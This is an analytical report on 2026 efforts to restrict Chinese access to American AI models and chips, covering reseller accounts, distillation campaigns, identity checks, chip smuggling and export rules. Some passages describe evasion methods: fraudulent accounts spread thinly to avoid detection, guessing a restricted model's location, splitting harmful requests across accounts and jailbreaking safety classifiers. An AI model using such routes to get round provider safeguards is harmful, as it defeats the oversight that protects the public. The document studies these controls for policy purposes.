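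Some customers got no discount. One reseller charged the full official price for its supposed GPT-5 and about seven times the official price for an older Gemini. Another charged 9% above the official price for a service that looked like a small Chinese model. Resellers evidently don't all charge Qian's 10%, which may be specific to Claude or to 2026. Across the 24 services, a higher price did not predict a more faithful model, but a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

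By the time the team wrote up its results, four of the 17 resellers had closed. Some other resellers had begun displaying badges that certify their models, but these may be no better than the fake purity certificates on gray-market peptides. Demand has continued anyway. Many of the papers' authors worked at Chinese institutions without official access, and they may have preferred an unreliable GPT-5 to none.

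### Location blocks, ownership rules and identity checks

Anthropic's basic controls are a list of supported countries and a registration process that requires a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. These stop someone in Shanghai from signing up directly, but not from paying a reseller that already has an account.

On 5 September 2025 the company extended the ban to any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. Until then, a Chinese company could get access through a subsidiary in another country. The new rule should work best on large companies that buy under their own names and don't want to be caught lying. No published figures show how many companies lost access, or how many of them then turned to transfer stations.

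In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Qian, it was the first major consumer AI company to check identity this thoroughly. It asks only when a particular use or a warning sign prompts a check. Qian writes in the acknowledgements of using Claude in mainland China, through a connection in Singapore, without triggering one. Stations can pass the check with forged documents or by recruiting real people. In an earlier trade, sellers collected iris scans in Cambodia and Kenya for the Worldcoin identity system and sold them for under $30. Spread over a year of heavy use, $30 would add very little to a station's costs.

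There is little evidence on whether these controls worked. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and suggests that much of this use came from Chinese users. That is plausible, but Singapore's wealth and many technology companies could also explain it. A better test would compare the stations' prices before and after the identity checks began, since making accounts harder to get should raise the price of resold access. Nobody seems to have published these data. Prices were low after the checks began, which suggests that the checks added little cost, and American security agencies still described transfer stations as an active route five months later.

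The controls do create some drawbacks for buyers that the price doesn't reflect. A customer of a transfer station gives a stranger all their code and questions, may receive a worse model, and can lose the service overnight. A bank or a hospital would probably refuse those terms, while a student might not care. So the controls have probably been much more effective at keeping Claude from cautious organisations in China than from individuals.

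### How distillation works

Access to a model gets used up, but a customer can save the model's answers in an ordinary file, copy it, and keep using it after the account is gone. The customer can also improve another model by training it on those answers, a process called distillation.

1. The developer picks a skill, such as fixing bugs, and writes thousands of tasks that call for it.
2. A strong "teacher" model does the tasks, and the developer saves its answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them.
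3. The developer discards bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. The developer trains a weaker "student" model on what remains. The student reads each task, gives a probability to every possible next token, and is adjusted to make the teacher's actual choice more likely.

Training usually measures the student's error on each token as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. Raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the error from about 2.3 to about 0.7. Reducing the error over millions of tokens teaches the student to produce the kind of answer the teacher would give, including on tasks the student hasn't seen.

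The teacher can also help by grading the student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the teacher supplies the scores, the student can learn from its judgement without copying its sentences.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small case from 2024 in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with a second OpenAI model to make 10,750 examples in two languages, then used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers short of computing power because they can reuse the result of one expensive query.

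A distilled model does not fully reproduce its teacher, because it learns mainly what the tasks covered and its own size limits what it can absorb. F2 cotton seed also falls short of its parent, but it only gets worse, while a developer can keep improving a distilled model by other means.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The main targets were programming, reasoning and the use of software tools.

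The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Spreading the work this thinly makes each account look ordinary. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking across accounts for shared payment methods, synchronised timing and huge numbers of nearly identical prompts aimed at one skill.

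Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three developers with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax before the resulting model came out. During that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic, which competes with these companies, published a summary but not the underlying records. But the accusations are specific enough for the companies to dispute, and none had answered publicly when TechInformed reported them. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that month, and Google described one attack of 100,000 queries.

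The White House took up the complaint on 23 April. In a memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. He conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times. In the memo, he promised that the government would share information with companies and help coordinate their defences. On 22 April, a House committee had advanced a bill that would list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

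Qian thinks that most of the trade in proxy accounts serves ordinary people who want a better or cheaper model, and that Anthropic and the White House are wrong to treat the accounts as something a few Chinese laboratories built for distillation. Punishing those laboratories would not end the trade, because ordinary customers would keep the proxy stations in business.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory in September (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had accused, and wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies reportedly used transfer stations, cloud providers, ordinary developer accounts and premium subscriptions shared by teams. The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their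 models' answers when they suspect distillation. Altering answers would make stolen ones less useful, but it would also quietly harm any honest customer the developer wrongly suspected.

Parts of the advisory look careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of these models. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These slips are a reason not to rely on the details, but they don't refute the main charge, which agrees with what the American companies had reported separately.

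### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

Chinese officials replied to the complaint in private at a meeting in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters, but they made no concrete commitments. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai calls the April memo part of "a new round of technology controls" and attributes it to American unease about China's open models.

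The officials are right that distillation is widely used and legitimate. Anthropic agrees, and AI developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The Americans object to distilling a competitor's model against its terms, through accounts opened under false pretences. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, so the dispute is largely about contracts and fraud.

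People disagree more sharply about how much distillation matters. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' development. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China, and argues that people who see Chinese progress as proof that those limits failed are overlooking distillation. The Chinese developers naturally want credit for their own work.

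The number of exchanges alone doesn't show how much they matter for training. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted produced 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 17 trillion a large model might be trained on. But a small amount of good material can matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, and the Shanghai researchers thought 5,000 answers were worth using. Anthropic's count also leaves out exchanges it didn't detect and everything taken from its competitors.

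Distillation can't be sufficient by itself. Anyone with a transfer-station account can collect Claude's answers cheaply, yet only a handful of Chinese companies have produced models close to the leading ones. They must have something else, such as skilled engineers and enough chips. It is much harder to tell whether they would be three months or two years further behind without distillation. Nobody could find out unless a developer lost access to American models for a long time.

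The uneven results of some Chinese models fit the American account fairly well. GLM-5.2 scored high on published mathematics problems and low on CAISI's private programming test, as a model that had learned from examples of particular skills might. A model whose developer had trained hard for the published tests might show the same pattern. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. If Chinese models come close to the leading models but don't catch up, that would be some evidence for the researchers' view.

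### What the provider can no longer trace

When a request comes through a transfer station, Anthropic sees the station's account and location instead of the user's, but it can still refuse the request. A request that reaches Claude runs on servers Anthropic controls or licenses, with the usual safeguards. Qian writes that the station's operator, not the developer, controls how the model runs for these customers, but this is true only when the operator substitutes another model.

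The developer can no longer connect a request to a person. If a user asks for something dangerous, suspending the account inconveniences the station and its other customers, and the user can go to another station. Someone could also divide a harmful project into innocent-looking pieces and spread them across several accounts. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across accounts and once exposed a network producing search-engine spam. But spam is repetitive, and a few scattered questions from one careful person would be far harder to connect. Even without resellers, Anthropic knows less about its customers than a government might want. In June 2026, it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

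Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has linked resold access to cyberattacks. Its report *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, described a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre as attributing attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

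The centre did not say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models. It also found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. If resellers disappeared, many of these attackers could presumably switch to an open model with slightly worse results.

### Outsiders on a restricted model

Some models are not sold to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and released it only to selected organisations. A small group of outsiders reportedly began using it the same day.

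The Next Web, following a Bloomberg report of 21 April, describes the group as members of a private chat channel who collect information about unreleased models. They apparently guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had labelled earlier ones. Fortune (2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, and reportedly still had access at the time. According to the report, it had not used the model for cyberattacks.

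Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, without confirming that the access had occurred. A live demonstration would be hard to fake, however. No other case of outsiders using a model reserved for vetted customers has comparable public evidence.

Nobody seems to have sold anything, so this was a leak rather than a gray market. It resembles the LLaMA leak, since in both cases somebody with authorized access apparently made the leak possible. More people have that access than the number of approved customers suggests, because suppliers and contractors need it too. But LLaMA's weights could never be recalled, while Anthropic could shut the group out of Mythos once it found how they were getting in. The group was able to use Mythos for about two weeks because Anthropic took that long to notice.

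## Smuggled AI chips

Stolen weights and distilled models both need chips to run on, and chips can't be copied like files. Only a few companies can make the leading chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and those chips depend on a specialised kind of memory that is in short supply. This gives chips a chokepoint that weights lack. But unlike a refrigerant, a smuggled chip isn't used up, and it stays useful for years, until newer chips make it too slow to be worth running.

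A smuggler also has to move a great many chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned American rule on model weights, would take about 2.9 million chip-days on Nvidia's H100, which performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training. A single server with eight chips would need almost a thousand years. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips connected to each other. These figures are rough, but no reasonable correction would reduce that number to what a suitcase can hold.

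### The export rules in December 2026

The United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended the requirement to shipments to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company is located, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains. BIS (2026) restated the rule in guidance in May, apparently because some exporters thought it had lapsed.

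The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, made it easier to get a licence for the H200, a good chip but no longer Nvidia's best. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, tightened the controls on countries that smugglers route chips through and on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies.

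| Who gets the chips | Rule |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China, chips better than the H200 | Licence needed, and BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Buyers in China, the H200 and weaker controlled chips | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| Chinese-owned companies outside China | Licence needed |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
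| Data centres anywhere abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed, decided case by case |

H200 licences require an independent American laboratory to test the chips and the exporter to list any remote users in China and several other countries, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The US government also takes 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, but it has since stopped shipping them and told analysts in November that its forecasts include no more, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The legal route into mainland China therefore still exists but is currently unused.

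### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could usually rent them in another country. This was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes one of the largest companies renting out chips, a Singapore company called Megaspeed. It bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees, so a company like this is foreign mainly in a legal sense.

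Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, argues that Washington had largely chosen this system, and for good reasons. One advantage is that American officials can threaten the owner of a chip in Malaysia, who can then cut off the tenant, whereas nobody can cut off the user of a chip in a warehouse in Shenzhen.

The November rule uses this leverage. It applies once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, which would take ten years to complete the training run above.

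Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a landlord can't escape the limit by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected landlords. Those chips would be of little use for training a leading model, but they would work well enough for answering customers' requests. Landlords who were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

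The rule leaves at least one large gap. Chinese companies can lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from China, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. A bill on remote access has passed the House but is not yet law.

### How many chips get through

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was asked about smuggling at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 and replied, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In May 2025 he had seen no evidence of it. Hardly anyone now disputes that the trade exists, but its size is very uncertain.

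The best-documented estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is for 2024 and comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the think tank CNAS. Grunewald and Fist built a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases and allows for the chance that some reports are wrong. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China that year, with a median of 140,000. Those chips would make up 1% to 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024 (median 10%), and 1% to 30% of its computing power for running models (median 6%).

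Much of the evidence came from journalists. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for servers with 2,400 H100s, and Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting $390 million worth of servers. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. When sellers stated their stock, listings for whole servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for loose cards about 400, which implies roughly 100,000 H100s across all the listings. Some brokers may well have advertised the same stock, or stock they only hoped to get. The biggest deals probably never appeared on a public website. The researchers call these data patchy and likely unreliable.

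At one point they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips. Their model doesn't support that much confidence, since its range starts at 10,000. Their October 2023 guess was probably far too low, though. They gave even odds then that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips in 2024.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis give a much larger figure, writing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip draws 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is between 750,000 and 1.1 million chips. The figure appears to be a running total rather than one year's trade. Outsiders can't easily check it because the firm sells the underlying data.

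One piece of public evidence for chip smuggling is a mismatch in customs records, much like the one that exposed Nepal's trade in CFCs. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending. Most of that gap can arise without smuggling, because China records where a good was made and Taiwan records where it went next. If a server is made in Taiwan and resold to China from Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. Many of these servers are also unrestricted. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each in 2026, far too much for an ordinary server but about right for one with eight AI chips.

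Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade for 2026. At $400,000 a server, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. They call the trade statistics "infallible", which is too strong because they infer the product from average prices, but it is hard to think of another product that would fit those prices.

Neither figure includes rented chips. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This is consistent with the 10% in the CNAS paper, since it covers a later period and includes renting, which was mostly legal. Quoting "half" as the smuggled share misreads the estimate.

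### Who diverts the chips

The smugglers in the press reports relabelled shipments as tea or toys. The biggest cases involve people much closer to the manufacturer.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth. At the average price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 a chip, that would be about 74,000 chips. Grunewald points out that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with that capacity could have seen that something was odd. The charges are unproven, but if they are right, the diversion began with an insider at an authorised manufacturer.

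In a similar case, prosecutors in Singapore have charged the chief executive of Aperia, one of the first companies in Southeast Asia that Nvidia named as an official cloud partner. He has pleaded not guilty. Both cases fit well with Beckert and Wehinger's observation that most illegal trade takes place inside legal markets. A customs officer looking for hidden goods would have found properly labelled servers going to a company with a genuine order.

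Megaspeed, also an Nvidia cloud partner, shows how hard it can be to establish that chips have gone missing. It imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, and could not find about 50,000 of them. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said that it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Both may be telling the truth, but it would be odd for a rental company to keep chips in warehouses when they lose value every month.

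If all 50,000 did go to one buyer in China, they could complete the 10²⁶ run in about two months, but smuggled chips seem to be spread more widely. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, rents banned servers inside China, according to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald cites. A drone distributor reportedly owns the servers and got them from an arm of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.

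### The price of a smuggled chip

The order for 2,400 H100s cost $120 million, or $50,000 a chip including the servers, about 1.5 times Megaspeed's $34,000. But Megaspeed bought a mixture of chips over nearly three years, and other reports suggest a smaller price gap. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips were not substantially more expensive than legal ones in the United States, and that buyers in 2024 waited weeks rather than months for delivery. A former Megaspeed executive allegedly helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China for at least $7.5 billion, or $31,000 each, although this may be what middlemen paid rather than the price to final customers.

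So the gap in 2024 was probably somewhere between 1 and 1.5, which suggests that enforcement was adding very little to smugglers' costs.

Chinese developers may still have had fewer chips than they wanted. Large companies could legally rent chips abroad with no risk of seizure, which must have limited what smugglers could charge. The November rule removes much of that option. If rental companies obey it, more customers should turn to smugglers and the price inside China should rise. If the price hardly moves over the next year, either smugglers can expand easily or Chinese chips have become a good enough substitute.

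### Does smuggling defeat the controls?

Some critics think the controls do more harm than good. Castellano (2026) argues in an investment column, *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, that the controls hand Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon a market that subsidies could never have won for them. Huang (2026) maintains in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that America is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. Both arguments would hold even if nobody smuggled anything. Because of smuggling, critics can also complain that honest companies lose sales while China gets the chips anyway.

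Grunewald and Fist agree that smuggling significantly undermines the controls, and they want them properly enforced. They note that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. In their view, this dependence on foreign chips gives the controls their force, and it is also why people smuggle.

The smuggled share of China's computing power can't settle the dispute, because it also depends on the legal supply. Suppose China gets 100,000 smuggled chips and the equivalent of 900,000 from legal sources, a smuggled share of 10%. If a stricter rule cuts the legal supply to 100,000, the share rises to 50% even though smuggling hasn't increased. A critic could cite the 50% as proof that the rule failed, when China has only a fifth of the computing power it had before. The CNAS paper predicted a similar shift after April 2025, when the United States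 restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had been selling to China legally.

A more useful comparison is with what China would have bought without any controls. Nobody knows that amount, but its competitors' spending gives some idea. According to ABC News, five of the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, an increase of 75%. The $11 billion of suspicious trade is less than 2% of the 2026 figure. The comparison is unfair because capital spending includes land and buildings, and the $11 billion leaves out rented chips and whatever the statistics miss. But even if the true figure were five times higher, Chinese companies would be getting far fewer smuggled chips than their American rivals buy openly.

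On this evidence, the controls have probably cut the number of chips in China considerably, but failed to keep them from particular users. Alibaba and Moonshot are among the companies the rules were most obviously meant to constrain, and both reportedly use American chips they couldn't lawfully buy. A military laboratory that needs a few hundred chips could surely get them. Castellano's worry about Huawei is a separate one, that China could gain the capability by making its own chips. Stopping every smuggler wouldn't prevent that, and might even speed it up.

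The American government's limited enforcement, like Gujarat's failure to raid its seed producers, looks more like unwillingness than inability. In 2025 BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and in 2024 it reportedly had two in-house Mandarin speakers. The likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than twice its annual enforcement budget. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asking why "our government let him do that", meaning Huang's pursuit of profit at the expense of security.

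Events in November 2026 support that reading. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. One company's instruction was enough to interrupt a large part of the trade, including sales to honest buyers, whereas no one could have interrupted the trade in Brazil's soybeans that way.

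### Reporting, location checks and inspectors

Grunewald and Fist propose that exporters notify BIS whenever a controlled chip leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries or changes owner. They think BIS could require this under its existing powers. Officials could then trace a chip found in China back to the company it was diverted from. The 2026 rules provide some of this tracking through the lists of remote users for H200 sales and the reports on chips that American-owned companies receive in the five newly restricted countries.

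A second proposal is to verify chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 26 milliseconds, while a chip across the strait in Malaysia can answer a server in Singapore in one or two. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away but can't make it look closer. The method depends on the key staying inside the chip. It also can't locate a chip that its owner has disconnected, although a few thousand chips disconnecting in the same month would be a good reason for an inspection.

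The Chip Security Act would make a check of this kind compulsory. A House committee approved it in March 2026, but it was not yet law in November, when Congress was considering it for the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia staff privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could do the tracking. Foster has no written record of this, and Nvidia did not comment.

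The bill is weaker than its reputation. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be timed messages, periodic inspections or something else. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone who disclaims any legal experience, sensibly objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a company that knows the date can move its chips. The timing matters in cases like Megaspeed's, where 50,000 chips were missing at one audit and apparently present at a later one.

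Nvidia has developed its own tool to detect smuggling, called Fleet Intelligence, and on 30 November it announced that companies renting out its chips would have to verify who and where their users are, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Those users have the same reasons to hide as the customers of transfer stations, and may well find similar middlemen.

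Hiring more inspectors is the most conventional remedy. In 2025 the White House asked Congress to raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million, and Grunewald and Fist supported the request. They also want rewards for whistleblowers. A Senate bill of April 2025 would introduce these, modelled on a programme that has helped American financial regulators collect billions of dollars in penalties. Rewards might work particularly well for chips, because moving servers worth $2.5 billion takes accountants, freight agents and technicians, any of whom could report it.

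## Which controls held

Hiring more inspectors could help with AI chips, because inspectors can open crates and visit buildings, but it would not have helped with PGP once the program was on foreign computers. How well a control works seems to depend heavily on where it acts: on the producer or a scarce input, at the border, on the seller, on the buyer, or on what the buyer makes with the good. Less directly, a government can let a legal version compete with the illegal one, or outsiders can measure the trade without relying on the traders' records.

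The table lists the cases roughly in that order.

| Good | Control | What it achieved | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 refrigerant | Factory closures, trade licences, prosecutions | Cut smuggling, and eventually the supply itself | Few factories and tolerable substitutes |
| Methyl bromide | Production limits with exemptions | Cut legal production for controlled uses by about 60%; illegal trade unknown | Exempt uses give dealers a lawful source |
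| Illegal Bt cotton, Gujarat | Order to destroy the crop, ban on its supplier | Illegal planting kept growing for years | Others held the parent lines, and the state mostly left them alone |
| AI model weights | Developers' own security | No known theft of a leading language model, but leaks by people with permission | Few people hold the file; a thief might keep quiet |
| AI chips | Export licences | Probably far fewer chips in China, but not none for the companies targeted | Few manufacturers, but few inspectors too |
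| Modified soybeans, Brazil | Ban on planting and sale | Delayed planting by several years, though hardly in the far south | Farmers could copy the seed, which was legal in Argentina |
| HFC refrigerants, European Union | Sales quotas | Legal sales stayed within the limit, with a large illegal trade beside them | Easy foreign supply and small fines |
| Encryption software | Export licences | Weakened commercial products for years, but did not stop determined users | Companies needed foreign sales; PGP did not |
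| Retatrutide | Warning letters to sellers | Six of 14 sellers stopped, while the wider peptide trade grew | More than 100 sellers and little punishment |
| Herbicide-tolerant cotton, India | Raids on shops | Illegal seed still covers perhaps a quarter of cotton land | No legal substitute, and producers mostly untouched |
| Claude in China | Location blocks, ownership rule, identity checks | Probably deterred cautious organisations more than individuals | Resellers can get accounts cheaply |
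| Soybean royalties, Brazil | Tests at grain elevators | Made farmers pay, but kept the seed from nobody | Few elevators, cheap tests and a patent |
| GS-441524 for cats | Pharmacy supply on prescription | Gave owners a lawful source; effect on underground sales unknown | Nobody has published sales before and after |
| Bt cotton, India | More approved hybrids, price caps | Illegal share fell from 74% in 2003 to 16% in 2007 | Legal seed became better and cheaper |
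| CFC-11 | Air measurements, then inspections in China | Emissions fell back to near their earlier level, years late | The gas escapes into the air |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | American order of June 2026 | Shut out almost everyone for 18 days | One company could switch the models off |

### From the factory to the customer

Controls on producers have the best record. They worked where a handful of producers supplied everybody and a government was willing to press them, as with CFC-12. Gujarat could have put pressure on its seed producers but did little, which suggests that having a few producers to target is not enough. Illegal CFC-11 is a more worrying counterexample, because other people made the gas in secret after a government had closed the known plants. Closing a factory works in the long run only if nobody can profitably open another, which is a much safer assumption for leading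 AI chips than for a refrigerant.

Border checks are most useful against goods that have to cross repeatedly. If officers catch one shipment in ten, a smuggler who sends 20 a year has about an 88% chance of losing at least one. Someone carrying seed that breeds true needs to get through only once, and has a 90% chance on the first try. Seizures also have to cost smugglers enough to deter them. HFCs are bulky and get used up, so smugglers have to keep shipping them, but a smuggler could lose most of his shipments, pay the fines and still make money. The largest suspected chip diversions began as properly labelled shipments to authorised buyers, so officers at the first border had nothing to find.

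Pressure on sellers works when there are few of them and each has a lot to lose. One Florida distributor may have handled a quarter or more of the Freon smuggled into the United States at the peak, so prosecuting it mattered. The encryption rules similarly held back computer companies because they were large, easy to find and keen to protect their foreign sales. Pressure on sellers is less useful against retatrutide, because when one shop closes, its customers can order from another.

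Checks on buyers ought to work best on big companies, but Alibaba may be an exception. In a June 2026 letter to the Senate banking committee, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude, according to the Atlantic Council. That is almost twice the total Anthropic had attributed to three other Chinese developers in February. If the accusation is right, Alibaba decided the access was worth the risk of getting caught.

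A control on finished output works only if users must bring that output to someone who can test it cheaply and has a reason to. Such a control worked in Brazil, where soybean growers had to sell to a few grain elevators, but failed in Argentina, where the seed company had no patent to enforce against the elevators. Most AI output never passes through a similar checkpoint, since people who run an open-weight model on their own machines see its answers first and may never show them to anyone else.

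With a closed model, however, the developer can inspect every request and answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes doing this with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch an exchange and block it if it looks like a cyberattack. Classifiers make mistakes, and people can find prompts that get past them, known as jailbreaks, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well. A minor jailbreak may get answers only to some of those harmless requests, while a universal one would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. In June the company and the American government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the government shut the model down.

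### Legal supply and outside measurement

Legal supply shrank an illegal trade when the legal good was affordable and about as good as the illegal one, as with Indian Bt cotton after 2006. Retatrutide is evidence against this pattern, because the illegal trade in it grew while doctors were prescribing effective alternatives. A more basic limitation is that legalising a good ends the restriction on it. India could approve a cotton seed without losing much, since regulators had already judged the gene safe. A government that wants to keep a model from a rival's military would defeat that purpose by selling the model to that military.

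One option is to allow a weaker version of a restricted model, and Anthropic did something like this on its own initiative. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while only vetted organisations could use Mythos. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that institutions in about 15 countries had received access to Mythos through Anthropic's early-access programme. Fable presumably satisfies most programmers, but it does little for the people the restriction targets, who want the hacking ability that its safeguards block.

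Outside measurement needs a trace that traders can't easily suppress. CFC-11 left one in the air, but methyl bromide is hard to distinguish from what the sea emits. Measurement alone also doesn't stop the trade. India has had rough but alarming surveys and trade estimates of its illegal cotton for years, and no government has used them to act against the producers. Customs records and electricity demand give some idea of where AI chips have gone, but nothing comparable exists for model weights.

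### The order of 12 June 2026

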